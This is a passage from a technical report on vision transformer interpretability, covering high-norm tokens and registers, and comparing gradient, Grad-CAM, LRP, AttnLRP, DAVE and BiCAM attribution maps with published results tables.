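A high-norm token contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does, but more about the whole image. The gain in classification accuracy is small on ImageNet, but on aircraft and cars a high-norm token comes fairly close to the class token's 87.3% and 91.5%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

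### Trained registers

If the model needs somewhere to store such information, we can add tokens for it outside the image. Darcet and colleagues added tokens called registers, which start from learned vectors and contain no image content. The model discards them after the last layer. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with four registers each: DeiT-III, which learns from labels, OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DINOv2.

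High-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models. In DINOv2, the high-norm tokens were now among the registers, which also took over the information those patch tokens had held. In a version with one register, aircraft could be identified from that register with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from a high-norm patch token in the version without registers. ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

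Registers made the most difference to LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. This table gives the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly.

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

OpenCLIP is an exception. LOST used value vectors in that model, and the bright spots appeared in maps made from queries and keys but not in maps made from values. Darcet and colleagues infer that the value matrix discards the directions in which these tokens have high norms. A token can therefore receive a large attention weight without passing much on.

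### Moving the spots without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, instead looked for the part of an existing model that produces the high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms of some tokens jump after the MLP in layer 6, and the class token's attention concentrates on those tokens soon afterwards. Each number in the MLP's expanded vector is the activation of one neuron. Fewer than 10 neurons in that layer had consistently high activations on the affected tokens.

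Their method finds such neurons and redirects them:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch token whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For each neuron in the layers leading up to the jump, average its activation at the marked positions.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 45 for DINOv2-Large. These are the register neurons.
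4. Add one extra token, filled with zeros, to the input.
5. On each new image, copy every register neuron's highest activation to the extra token, and set that neuron to zero on all other tokens.

The long vector then forms on the extra token, and the bright spots disappear from the image. Jiang and colleagues could also move the activations to patches they chose, and they arranged the spots in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons did not move the spots, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations. This is good evidence that the register neurons cause the spots.

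| DINOv2-Large | Original | Trained registers | Untrained extra token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation score | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Objects located by LOST | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Overlap of attention map and object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The untrained token gives most of the benefit of trained registers. The model with trained registers has cleaner-looking attention maps and labels more pixels correctly as object or background (91.4%, against 87.6% for the original), but its maps overlap least with the object. That model came from a separate training run, so registers may not be responsible for the whole difference. In OpenCLIP, the untrained token raised the overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 but had almost no effect on LOST.

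Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to a patch's content when its token becomes high-norm. They gave CLIP photographs with a misleading word written over an object, and the word fooled the model in 50.5% of cases. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the word reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word in the image (7.6%). A patch's content can therefore lose nearly all its influence once its token becomes high-norm, even though the attention map is brightest there.

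### The five claims on other models

Most of the original analysis used a single model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five claims and tests them on more models, including Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which both reduce the token grid in stages.

| Original claim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Bright spots are high-norm tokens | Confirmed for DINOv2-giant. In DINOv2-Large, a token can get very high attention without a high norm. |
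| 2. Training large models produces high-norm tokens | Confirmed for the largest DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models, but DeiT-III-Small, OpenCLIP-Base and several small PVT models have them too. DINO, DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base don't. |
| 3. They occur where patches resemble their neighbours | Confirmed for DINOv2-giant, DeiT-III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base. The pattern is weak in Swin-Small, absent in PVT-b2 and reversed in DINOv2-Small. |
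| 4. They hold little local and much global information | Confirmed for DINOv2-giant and, less clearly, for DeiT-III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base. It does not carry over to Swin-Small or PVT-b2. |
| 5. Registers remove the spots without reducing accuracy | Confirmed for DINOv2, the only family with a released version that has registers. |

The second result partly corrects the emphasis of Darcet and colleagues, who had also noticed high-norm tokens in Base-size DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models. The fourth result is harder to judge. Below, "long" tokens are the 2% with the highest norms in each model, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

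| Model | Position, ordinary token | Position, long token | Class, ordinary token | Class, long token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| Swin-Small | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-Base as support for the original claim, but its evidence on local information is mixed. Position can be predicted correctly from its long tokens slightly more often than from ordinary ones, but the predictions are further off on average, and pixel reconstruction is much worse. The 100% position accuracy for PVT-b2 might only mean that its longest token always occurs in the same place. The 2% rule also guarantees some "outliers" in DINOv2-Small, even though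 that model has no distinct group of long vectors.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also gave the registers to a classifier alongside the class token and the average patch token. Accuracy did not improve in the Small and Base models and barely changed in the Large one, so on ImageNet the registers seem to add little information to the other tokens. However, *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers contain useful additional information when a model has to adapt to other tasks.

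### Stored information or a constant

A linear model may recover information from a token even if the network never uses that information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more direct test, which replaced every register vector in DINOv2, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. These averages contain nothing specific to the current image, but accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% in the Small model and stayed at 87.0% in the giant one. This suggests that registers work mostly as a bias, a constant vector that attention can add to its output.

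High-norm patch tokens in CLIP behaved similarly. Setting their two largest entries to zero lowered accuracy considerably, but setting those entries to their average values barely changed it. Jiang and colleagues found that switching off OpenCLIP's register neurons lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, and that supplying a constant key and value in each attention head restored it to 71.3%.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared several replacements for the registers in DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, again at every layer.

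| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2-Small accuracy | DINOv3-Small accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Replacing these tokens hurts performance only when the replacements are zeros, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The models seem to need plausible vectors in these positions, even if they don't come from the image. By contrast, replacing the class token with its average reduces accuracy to 0.1%.

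Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, dispute that registers are independent of the image. In DINOv2-giant, a few very large entries make the longest register vectors from different images look almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. Layer normalization shrinks those entries before attention uses the vector, and the smaller entries can still carry information about the image.

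When the class token's last attention step used only patches, the outputs of DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base matched their normal outputs almost perfectly. In the giant model, using only registers gave a closer match than using only patches.

Both this result and the unchanged 87.0% can be right, because averaging the registers at every layer gives the model a chance to carry the information in other tokens, whereas an intervention in the last layer comes too late for that. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a similar redundancy, in which other tokens develop extreme norms after the original high-norm tokens are masked. The giant model may normally store image information in its registers and read it from them, but still be able to work without doing so.

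### Meaning in registers, texture in long patch tokens?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders to study what both kinds of token contain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. They trained one on registers and another on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, both from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. They then used Gemma 3, an image-and-text model, to describe the patches that activated each feature most.

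Register features tended to correspond to high-level concepts, while features of the long patch tokens tended to correspond to background and texture. Varma and colleagues propose that long patch tokens serve as a "texture sink", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that they hold global information. I would give this proposal little weight as an explanation of true high-norm tokens, since Darcet and colleagues found none in DINOv2-Small. The captions may also mislead, because they describe the patch at a token's position, which may differ from what the token contains. If a token on blank sky held the identity of an aircraft, the caption would still describe sky.

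Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token. The similarity between the model's original and altered representations fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm patch tokens. But removing the five least active register features caused nearly the same drop, 47.05%, so the effect can't depend much on what the top features mean.

They attribute the disruption to a threshold, because replacing one register with an average changed almost nothing, while replacing a second had a large effect. But Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers in the same model with averages and still found a patch similarity of 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold. The register autoencoder also reconstructed its tokens poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63. The disruption may therefore come largely from giving later layers unfamiliar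 vectors, as it does when registers are replaced with zeros.

### Is the bright spot an error?

A bright spot on empty sky reflects a real attention weight, and for models such as DINOv2-giant there is good evidence that the token there contains global information. One could therefore argue that the map is accurate. It is less clear that the class token attends to that token in order to collect the information, since a constant in its place can often work as well.

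A bigger problem for this defence is that it ties the information to a place in the image. The information is in a token, whose original position no longer matters much. Jiang and colleagues moved the spots out of the image without lowering accuracy, so a spot's location does not show which part of the image supported the classification. Such a bright spot measures attention correctly, but it should not be read as evidence from that patch.

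We can't dismiss every bright background patch in this way, because a classifier may really use grass to recognise cows. Checking the token's norm helps, but in DINOv2-Large, a token can attract extreme attention without a high norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that high norms and extreme attention can also occur separately in language models. They attribute the usual overlap largely to where the network applies normalization.

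### What a clean map leaves out

Registers remove the false spots, but a map of the image cannot show attention to the registers, because they have no position in the image. Suppose the class token gives 0.80 of its attention to registers, 0.15 to a cow and 0.05 to grass. After rescaling, the map gives the cow 75% and the grass 25%, the same as if the registers had received no attention. The map also would not show whether the registers had collected most of their information from the grass in earlier layers.

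Lappe and Giese found that the class token in DINOv2-Large and DINOv2-giant gave more of its last-layer attention to registers than it did in the smaller models, though the amount varied widely between images. For one photograph with a clean map from the giant model, the part of the attention output that came from patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the whole output. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so the map showed a contribution that had little to do with the result. This was an extreme case, but in both larger models, a classifier trained on the full output also did poorly when given only the patch contribution.

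Removing the registers does not solve the problem. In DINOv2-giant without registers, the class token is already close to its final value before the last layer, and most of it passes through that layer's skip connection. A last-layer map therefore shows only where the model attended to make a small correction. Lappe and Giese found no such disconnect between the map and the final class token in DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base, so in those models a last-layer map is a better guide to which patch tokens the model used. Those tokens may still contain information from elsewhere in the image.

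Clean maps don't guarantee better localization either. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box. Adding registers slightly lowered this rate, from 42.7% to 41.5% of images for a ViT trained with labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP. They regard high norms as only a late symptom of object information spreading into background tokens. Their own method, which builds the class token from selected patch features during training, raised the label-trained ViT's rate from 42.7% to 55.1% and also removed the high norms.

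## Gradient and relevance methods that divide the class score

Attention rollout gives the same map for "cow" as for "dog". Gradient and relevance methods start from the score of one class and work backwards through the network to the patches or pixels. Many also divide the score among them, so that the numbers on the map add up to a known total. This gives the numbers a clear scale, but it doesn't show that each patch received the right share.

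### Four uses of the gradient

Let F(x) be the class score of an image x. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as one input xᵢ (one colour channel of one pixel) increases and the others stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass give this rate for all 224 × 224 × 3 inputs, so gradients take little compute. Four common methods use them differently. In the table, x′ is a baseline image and m is the number of samples or steps.

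| Method | Value for input i | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | absolute value of ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 forward and backward pass |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 forward and backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over m copies of the image with random noise added | m forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ at m points on the straight line from x′ to x | m forward and backward passes |

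Saliency measures sensitivity, not contribution. For example, if F = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, the score is 2.3. Saliency gives 3 and 1, because the score is more sensitive to x₁. Input times gradient gives 0.3 and 2, because x₂ contributes most of the score. In a linear model like this one, input times gradient divides the score exactly between the inputs. A ViT is nonlinear, so the products need not add up to the score.

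A gradient also describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the image. For example, the gradient of f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 3 is 0, because the output stops rising once x reaches 1. Saliency and input times gradient therefore both give 0, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is strong enough to push x below 1.

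Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, which equals f(3) − f(0). For any network, the values add up to F(x) − F(x′), apart from small errors due to the finite number of steps. This property is called completeness.

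The cow's two ears from the start of this report illustrate saturation. If each ear is an input with value 1 and the score is 4 × min(ear₁ + ear₂, 1), both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients, starting from a baseline without ears, gives each ear 2 points.

However, integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so it gives 0 to any pixel that matches the baseline. If a model recognises a cow by its black patches and the baseline is black, the map gives those patches 0 and credits brighter pixels instead. Completeness still holds, so checking the total does not reveal the omission. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey pixels. Input times gradient has this problem wherever the input is 0, which is often a mid-tone because most ViTs rescale colours before the first layer.

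These methods do not perform very well on ViTs. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of ImageNet photographs with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. Their faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. On ViT-B/16, a random order scored 0.01, input times gradient 0.80 and integrated gradients 1.54. SmoothGrad scored −0.04, no better than chance. One reason may be that it averages signed gradients without multiplying by the input, so a positive value doesn't mean the pixel supported the class.

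Achtibat and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of a deep network change erratically between nearly identical inputs. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both average over many inputs, but the averaging did not remove the noise here.

### Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens

Grad-CAM avoids some of this noise by stopping at a late layer instead of going back to the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce a stack of feature maps. A feature map Aᵏ contains the value of one learned feature at every position. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map by averaging its gradient over all positions, then adds the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

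weight αₖ = average over positions of ∂F/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

For ViT-B/16, we leave out the class token and arrange the 196 patch tokens in their 14 by 14 grid. Each of the 768 token dimensions then acts as a feature map over this grid.

The choice of layer is critical, because the final patch tokens get no gradient when the classifier uses only the class token. The patch tokens entering the last layer do get a gradient, because its attention step computes keys and values from them. The usual solution is therefore to use a hook, a piece of code that records values and their gradients at one point in the network, on the normalization at the input of the last layer.

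Averaging the gradients over positions loses nothing in a model such as Swin, whose classifier uses the average of the final tokens, because the gradient is the same at each of those tokens. In a ViT with a class token, the gradient varies between patches. For a single attention head, if we ignore the effect of the patches on the attention weights, the gradient at each patch token is its attention weight times a vector that all the patches share. Averaging removes the differences between the weights, so two tokens that have equal components along the shared vector get the same brightness, even if the class token's attention weight is 0.2 for one and zero for the other.

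*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, adapts Grad-CAM differently, using the class token's attention weights in the last layer as the feature maps. Achtibat and colleagues tested this version, and it scored only 0.27. Both versions are called Grad-CAM, but this score is little evidence of how well the one with a token grid works.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a separate coefficient for each position. If g is the gradient there and S is the sum of the feature map over all positions, the usual formula is

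coefficient = g² / (2g² + S g³) = 1 / (2 + S g)

The method uses only positive gradients. In a convolutional network, the feature maps usually come from a ReLU and contain no negative numbers, so S g cannot be negative and the denominator is at least 2. The normalized tokens of a ViT contain many negative numbers, so S can be negative, and a small change in the gradient can then reverse the sign of a large coefficient. With S = −100, for example, a gradient of 0.019 gives a coefficient of 10, while a gradient of 0.021 gives −10.

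Global attention lets gradients of different sizes reach all 196 positions in all 768 feature maps, and a few gradients near the critical value can dominate the result. This is a likely reason Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ collapses on ViTs with global attention.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class score as the relevance of the output and divides it backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

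Proportional sharing works well in a linear layer whose contributions all have the same sign. Transformers complicate it because skip connections can add large numbers of opposite sign, and attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image.

Suppose the two branches of a skip connection have values 1,001 and −1,000, which sum to 1. Splitting a relevance of 1 in proportion to these values gives 1,001 and −1,000. This conserves the total but makes the individual relevances very large. For a product uv, the derivative rule that Chefer and colleagues start from assigns the whole product to both u and v, so the total doubles.

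Chefer and colleagues deal with both problems by rescaling. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. In a linear layer, share relevance in proportion to the contributions, but skip the negative ones.
3. At skip connections and matrix products, compute relevance for both inputs, then rescale the two sets so that the combined total stays the same.
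4. At each attention matrix, multiply the relevance of every weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers, as in rollout, and place the class token's row on the patch grid.

In the example with 1,001 and −1,000, the rescaling in step 3 gives each branch about 0.5. This stops the values from exploding but also removes the minus sign, so the branch that nearly cancelled the other now counts as support.

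On ViT-B and ImageNet, this method improved on rollout in both deletion tests. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.03 when the most relevant pixels were removed first (20.05 for rollout, lower is better) and 54.16 when the least relevant were removed first (53.10 for rollout, higher is better). A version that used only the last layer kept most of the improvement in the first test (18.01) but scored slightly below rollout in the second (52.43). The gradient in step 4 also makes the map depend on the class. Plain LRP starts from the chosen class too, but it scored 41.94 for the predicted class and 41.93 for the true class, which suggests that its maps hardly changed between them.

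The early steps conserve relevance, but the final map does not divide the class score, because step 4 multiplies relevance by a gradient and discards negative results. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this approximates an average of squared relevance and that the map can't show evidence against the class. They also cite later work by Chefer and colleagues in which using only attention times gradient, without relevance, improved faithfulness in some attention layers.

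### AttnLRP and its rules for attention

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to pass relevance through the whole attention step without the final rollout. In the earlier example, the sky has weight 0.7 and value 0, and the ear has weight 0.3 and value 6. The attention step adds 1.8 points, so suppose its output receives a relevance of 1.8.

The rule for matrix products first divides relevance among the terms of the sum, in proportion to their size. The sky's term is 0 and gets nothing, and the ear's term gets all 1.8. The rule then splits each term's relevance equally between its two factors, so the ear's attention weight and the ear's value vector get 0.9 each. In symbols, the output O is the product of the attention weights A and the values V, and the relevance of the weight from token j to token i is

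R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ R(Oⱼₚ) / (2 Oⱼₚ + ε)

where p runs over the entries of the value vector and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The 2 in the denominator is the equal split, which stops the total from doubling.

The relevance of the attention weights must next pass through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the current input (a first-order Taylor expansion). If zᵢ is a score before the softmax and sᵢ is the resulting share, the rule is

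R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × total relevance of all the shares)

Scores of 1.85 for the sky and 1 for the ear produce shares of about 0.7 and 0.3. The ear's score gets a relevance of 1 × (0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.63, and the sky's score gets 1.85 × (0 − 0.7 × 0.9) = −1.17. The sky's relevance is negative because the sky takes attention away from the ear. A method that passes relevance only through the values would give the sky 0.

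The two results add up to −0.54, although the relevance that arrived was 0.9. AttnLRP assigns the missing 1.44 to a bias term, a constant that belongs to no input. This term reflects a real property of the softmax: it gives every token an equal share even when all its scores are zero, so part of its output can't come from the scores.

Earlier methods kept total relevance constant at this step, either by spreading the bias over the inputs or by passing each share's relevance straight to its score. Both can give relevance to a score of exactly zero, which makes the next step divide by a number close to zero. In a test on a language model, relevance values ran from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, compared with −4 to 4 under AttnLRP.

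AttnLRP treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant. A Taylor expansion at the current input would assign about 99% of the relevance to the bias term.

ViTs also need the γ-rule, which reduces noise from linear layers. In a linear layer with contributions of 10 and −9, proportional sharing turns a relevance of 1 into 10 and −9, and repeating this over many layers creates noise. The γ-rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. With γ = 1, the relevances become 20/11 and −9/11, or about 1.82 and −0.82, which are much smaller but still add up to 1. Achtibat and colleagues apply the rule to linear layers outside attention and say that γ needs tuning for accurate results.

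The table gives their faithfulness scores for ViT-B/16. CP-LRP is an earlier method that treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. KernelSHAP removes many random combinations of image regions and estimates each region's average effect.

| Method | Faithfulness score |
| --- | --- |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP without the γ-rule | 2.53 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
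| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples per image | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to CP-LRP raises the score by 3.53, while the new treatment of attention adds only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for standard ViTs and recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters. The attention rules made a larger difference in their language models. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

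### What conservation guarantees

Conservation means that a method neither creates nor loses relevance as it propagates the class score back to the input. A value of 2 on the map then represents 2 points of the class score, and any large negative area must be offset by a large positive one. AttnLRP conserves relevance only if we count the relevance assigned to the bias terms.

Conserving the class score does not guarantee that a method assigns relevance to the right parts of the image, since a rule that gave the whole score to the top-left pixel of every image would also conserve it.

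*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a less obvious failure in AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the factors. For example, inputs of 2, 3 and 4 give y = x₁x₂x₃ = 24. The network can compute this product in two ways, and the equal split assigns the inputs different relevance in each.

| Order of calculation | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
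| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both rows add up to 24, and both calculations give the same function. The relevance of x₁ doubles only because the network multiplies it last. Integrated gradients can't have this problem because it uses only the function's gradients, not the intermediate steps.

Real models that use linear attention, such as EfficientViT, can perform their matrix multiplications in different orders. You et al. trained a small linear-attention network on handwritten digits and computed AttnLRP maps for both orders. The average correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.79, although both orders compute the same function. An ordinary ViT cannot be reordered this simply because it applies a softmax between the products.

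They also compared the maps with the effect of setting each pixel to zero. AttnLRP's correlation with this effect was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both orders, but its correlation was −0.37. A map can therefore satisfy completeness and be independent of the order of calculation, yet still fail to predict the effect of setting a pixel to zero.

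Some disagreement is unavoidable, because removal measures something different. Setting any one of the three inputs above to zero lowers the product by 24, so the three effects add up to 72, and no method that divides a score of 24 can match them. Such a method could still rank pixels in a similar order to removal, but here the rankings also agreed poorly.

You et al. then tested BERT, a text model, on short film reviews. The correlation between relevance scores and the effect of removing words was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule introduces errors. On longer reviews, the two methods were almost equal (0.26 and 0.25). Since CP-LRP did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the ViT test, it isn't clear whether relevance should pass through the softmax at all.

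Position codes can also affect the class score. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for Transformers ignore these codes, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to position. A heat map over pixels has no natural place to show that relevance, for example if a model relied on an object being in the centre of the frame.

### Grid noise in pixel gradients

Pixel maps from a ViT often show a faint grid with the same spacing as the patches. Part of this grid comes from the patch embedding. In the backward pass, the learned matrix that turned each patch into a token also turns the token's gradient into a gradient for the patch's 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch's gradient is therefore a mixture of the same learned patterns, and the mixture changes at each patch border. Attention adds to the effect because an attention weight scales the gradient for a whole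 patch at once.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate this noise from the rest of the gradient. They begin with the observation that every layer of a ViT multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input, such as a table of attention weights. Leaving out the constant term, a layer computes L(x)x, and its gradient has two parts:

gradient = L(x) + (change in L as x changes) × x

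The first part, which they call the effective transformation, is what the layer did to this image. The second part describes how the layer's behaviour would change for a slightly different image, and it can be very large even when L barely changes. For example, if L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the gradient of L(x)x swings between about −9 and 11.

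DAVE builds its map as follows:

1. Make a copy of the image with a random small rotation (up to 20 degrees), a shift of up to a tenth of the image's width and height, and sometimes a horizontal flip. Add random noise.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient while treating attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates as constants. This leaves only the effective transformation.
3. Undo the rotation, shift and flip on the resulting map.
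4. Repeat this for 50 copies, average the maps and multiply the average by the original image.

The averaging in step 4 removes the grid because the patch borders stay fixed to the frame while the cow moves. Undoing the movement lines up the cow but puts the borders in different places.

Wróbel and colleagues tested localization in two ways. In the first, they joined four correctly classified photographs of different classes into one image and measured the share of the map's positive total that fell in the photograph of the chosen class. A uniform map would score 25%. In the second, they used single photographs and measured the share inside the object's bounding box. All figures are percentages.

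| Method | Right photograph, ViT-B | Right photograph, DeiT-III-B | Inside box, ViT-B | Inside box, DeiT-III-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input times gradient | 32.67 | 30.01 | 55.33 | 67.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 31.48 | 56.02 | 68.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.86 | 31.68 | 58.51 | 68.12 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 54.98 | 52.27 | 80.82 | 81.94 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 53.84 | 60.75 | 77.65 |
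| DAVE | 60.19 | 65.76 | 78.60 | 82.43 |

The test with four photographs is more useful here because a map can't do well by highlighting every object. DAVE is clearly ahead on DeiT-III-B and slightly on ViT-B. The three plain gradient methods are not far above 25%, which fits the complaint by Chefer and colleagues that such maps look much the same for every class. DAVE also did best when Wróbel and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first and measured how much the class probability fell.

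DAVE needs 50 runs per image to produce the cleaner map. It also treats attention weights as constants, so its map leaves out any patch that acts only by drawing attention away from other patches, such as the sky in the earlier example.

The noise is also strong. For ordinary ViTs, the most heavily altered copies contain the image at half strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, on a scale where the pixels of a typical image vary by about 1. The average therefore partly reflects how the model treats very noisy photographs. Such noise usually hides fine, faint texture first, so DAVE may understate a model's use of texture while removing the artefacts, and a smooth map is not evidence that the model ignored fine detail.

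### Evidence against a class

Most of the methods that combine attention with gradients discard negative values. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep them. Their method, BiCAM, looks at the last 8 of the 12 layers in ViT-B/16. In each layer, it takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output. The value for a patch is then

attention weight × (value vector · gradient)

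added up over all heads and layers, with no step that removes negative numbers. In a COCO photograph of an elephant and a zebra, asking about "tusker" makes the elephant positive and the zebra negative. Asking about "zebra" reverses the signs.

A negative value means that a very small change in the direction of the patch's contribution would lower the class score. Su and Luo warn that it does not measure the effect of removing the patch. Removing the zebra would also change the attention that every other patch receives, so the "tusker" score could rise or fall.

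BiCAM's one departure from the model's own calculation is to divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, which makes the attention weights more even. For the sky and the ear, the weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.6 and 0.4. The ear then gets about 2.4 points, though the attention step added only 1.8, so the map does not divide the class score exactly.

To test faithfulness, Su and Luo set patches to zero one at a time, in both orders, and subtracted one area from the other.

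| Method, ImageNet | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

AG-CAM, which also weights attention by gradients, is BiCAM's closest competitor and does slightly better when the most important patches are removed first. BiCAM's advantage comes entirely from tests that remove the least important patches first. We would expect negative values to help there, because they distinguish harmful patches from those that make no difference, while setting both to zero gives no basis for choosing which to remove first.

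Su and Luo's checks of BiCAM show a conflict between faithfulness and localization. On the VOC dataset, their chosen settings gave an overlap with the object of 0.370 and a faithfulness score of 0.463. Raising the temperature to 3 increased faithfulness to 0.490 but reduced the overlap to 0.206. Using all 12 layers also increased faithfulness (to 0.475) and reduced the overlap (to 0.284). They kept the settings with the best localization, so BiCAM's default maps are not the most faithful it can produce.

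They also propose using the ratio of positive to negative values to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the model. The ratio rose after all three attacks they tried, but their detection score compares an altered image with its clean original, which a defender would not normally have.

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) returns to positive evidence and concentrates on which heads and layers to include. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. It then weights each head by the total size of its gradients, which addresses the objection that a plain average weights irrelevant and important heads equally. But the head's map already contains those gradients, so doubling them roughly quadruples the head's influence.

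FocusViT then adds the layers' maps instead of multiplying them, because repeated multiplication can make a map fade or become uniform. It leaves out the early layers, starting from whichever layer gives the best faithfulness score on a validation set. It is about 12% slower than rollout.

Ali and colleagues write the gradient in the formula as that of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, but elsewhere describe it as sensitivity to the class score. The loss falls as the score of the correct class rises, so the two gradients have opposite signs. Setting negative products to zero therefore keeps evidence for the class if the gradient is of the score, but evidence against it if the gradient is of the loss.

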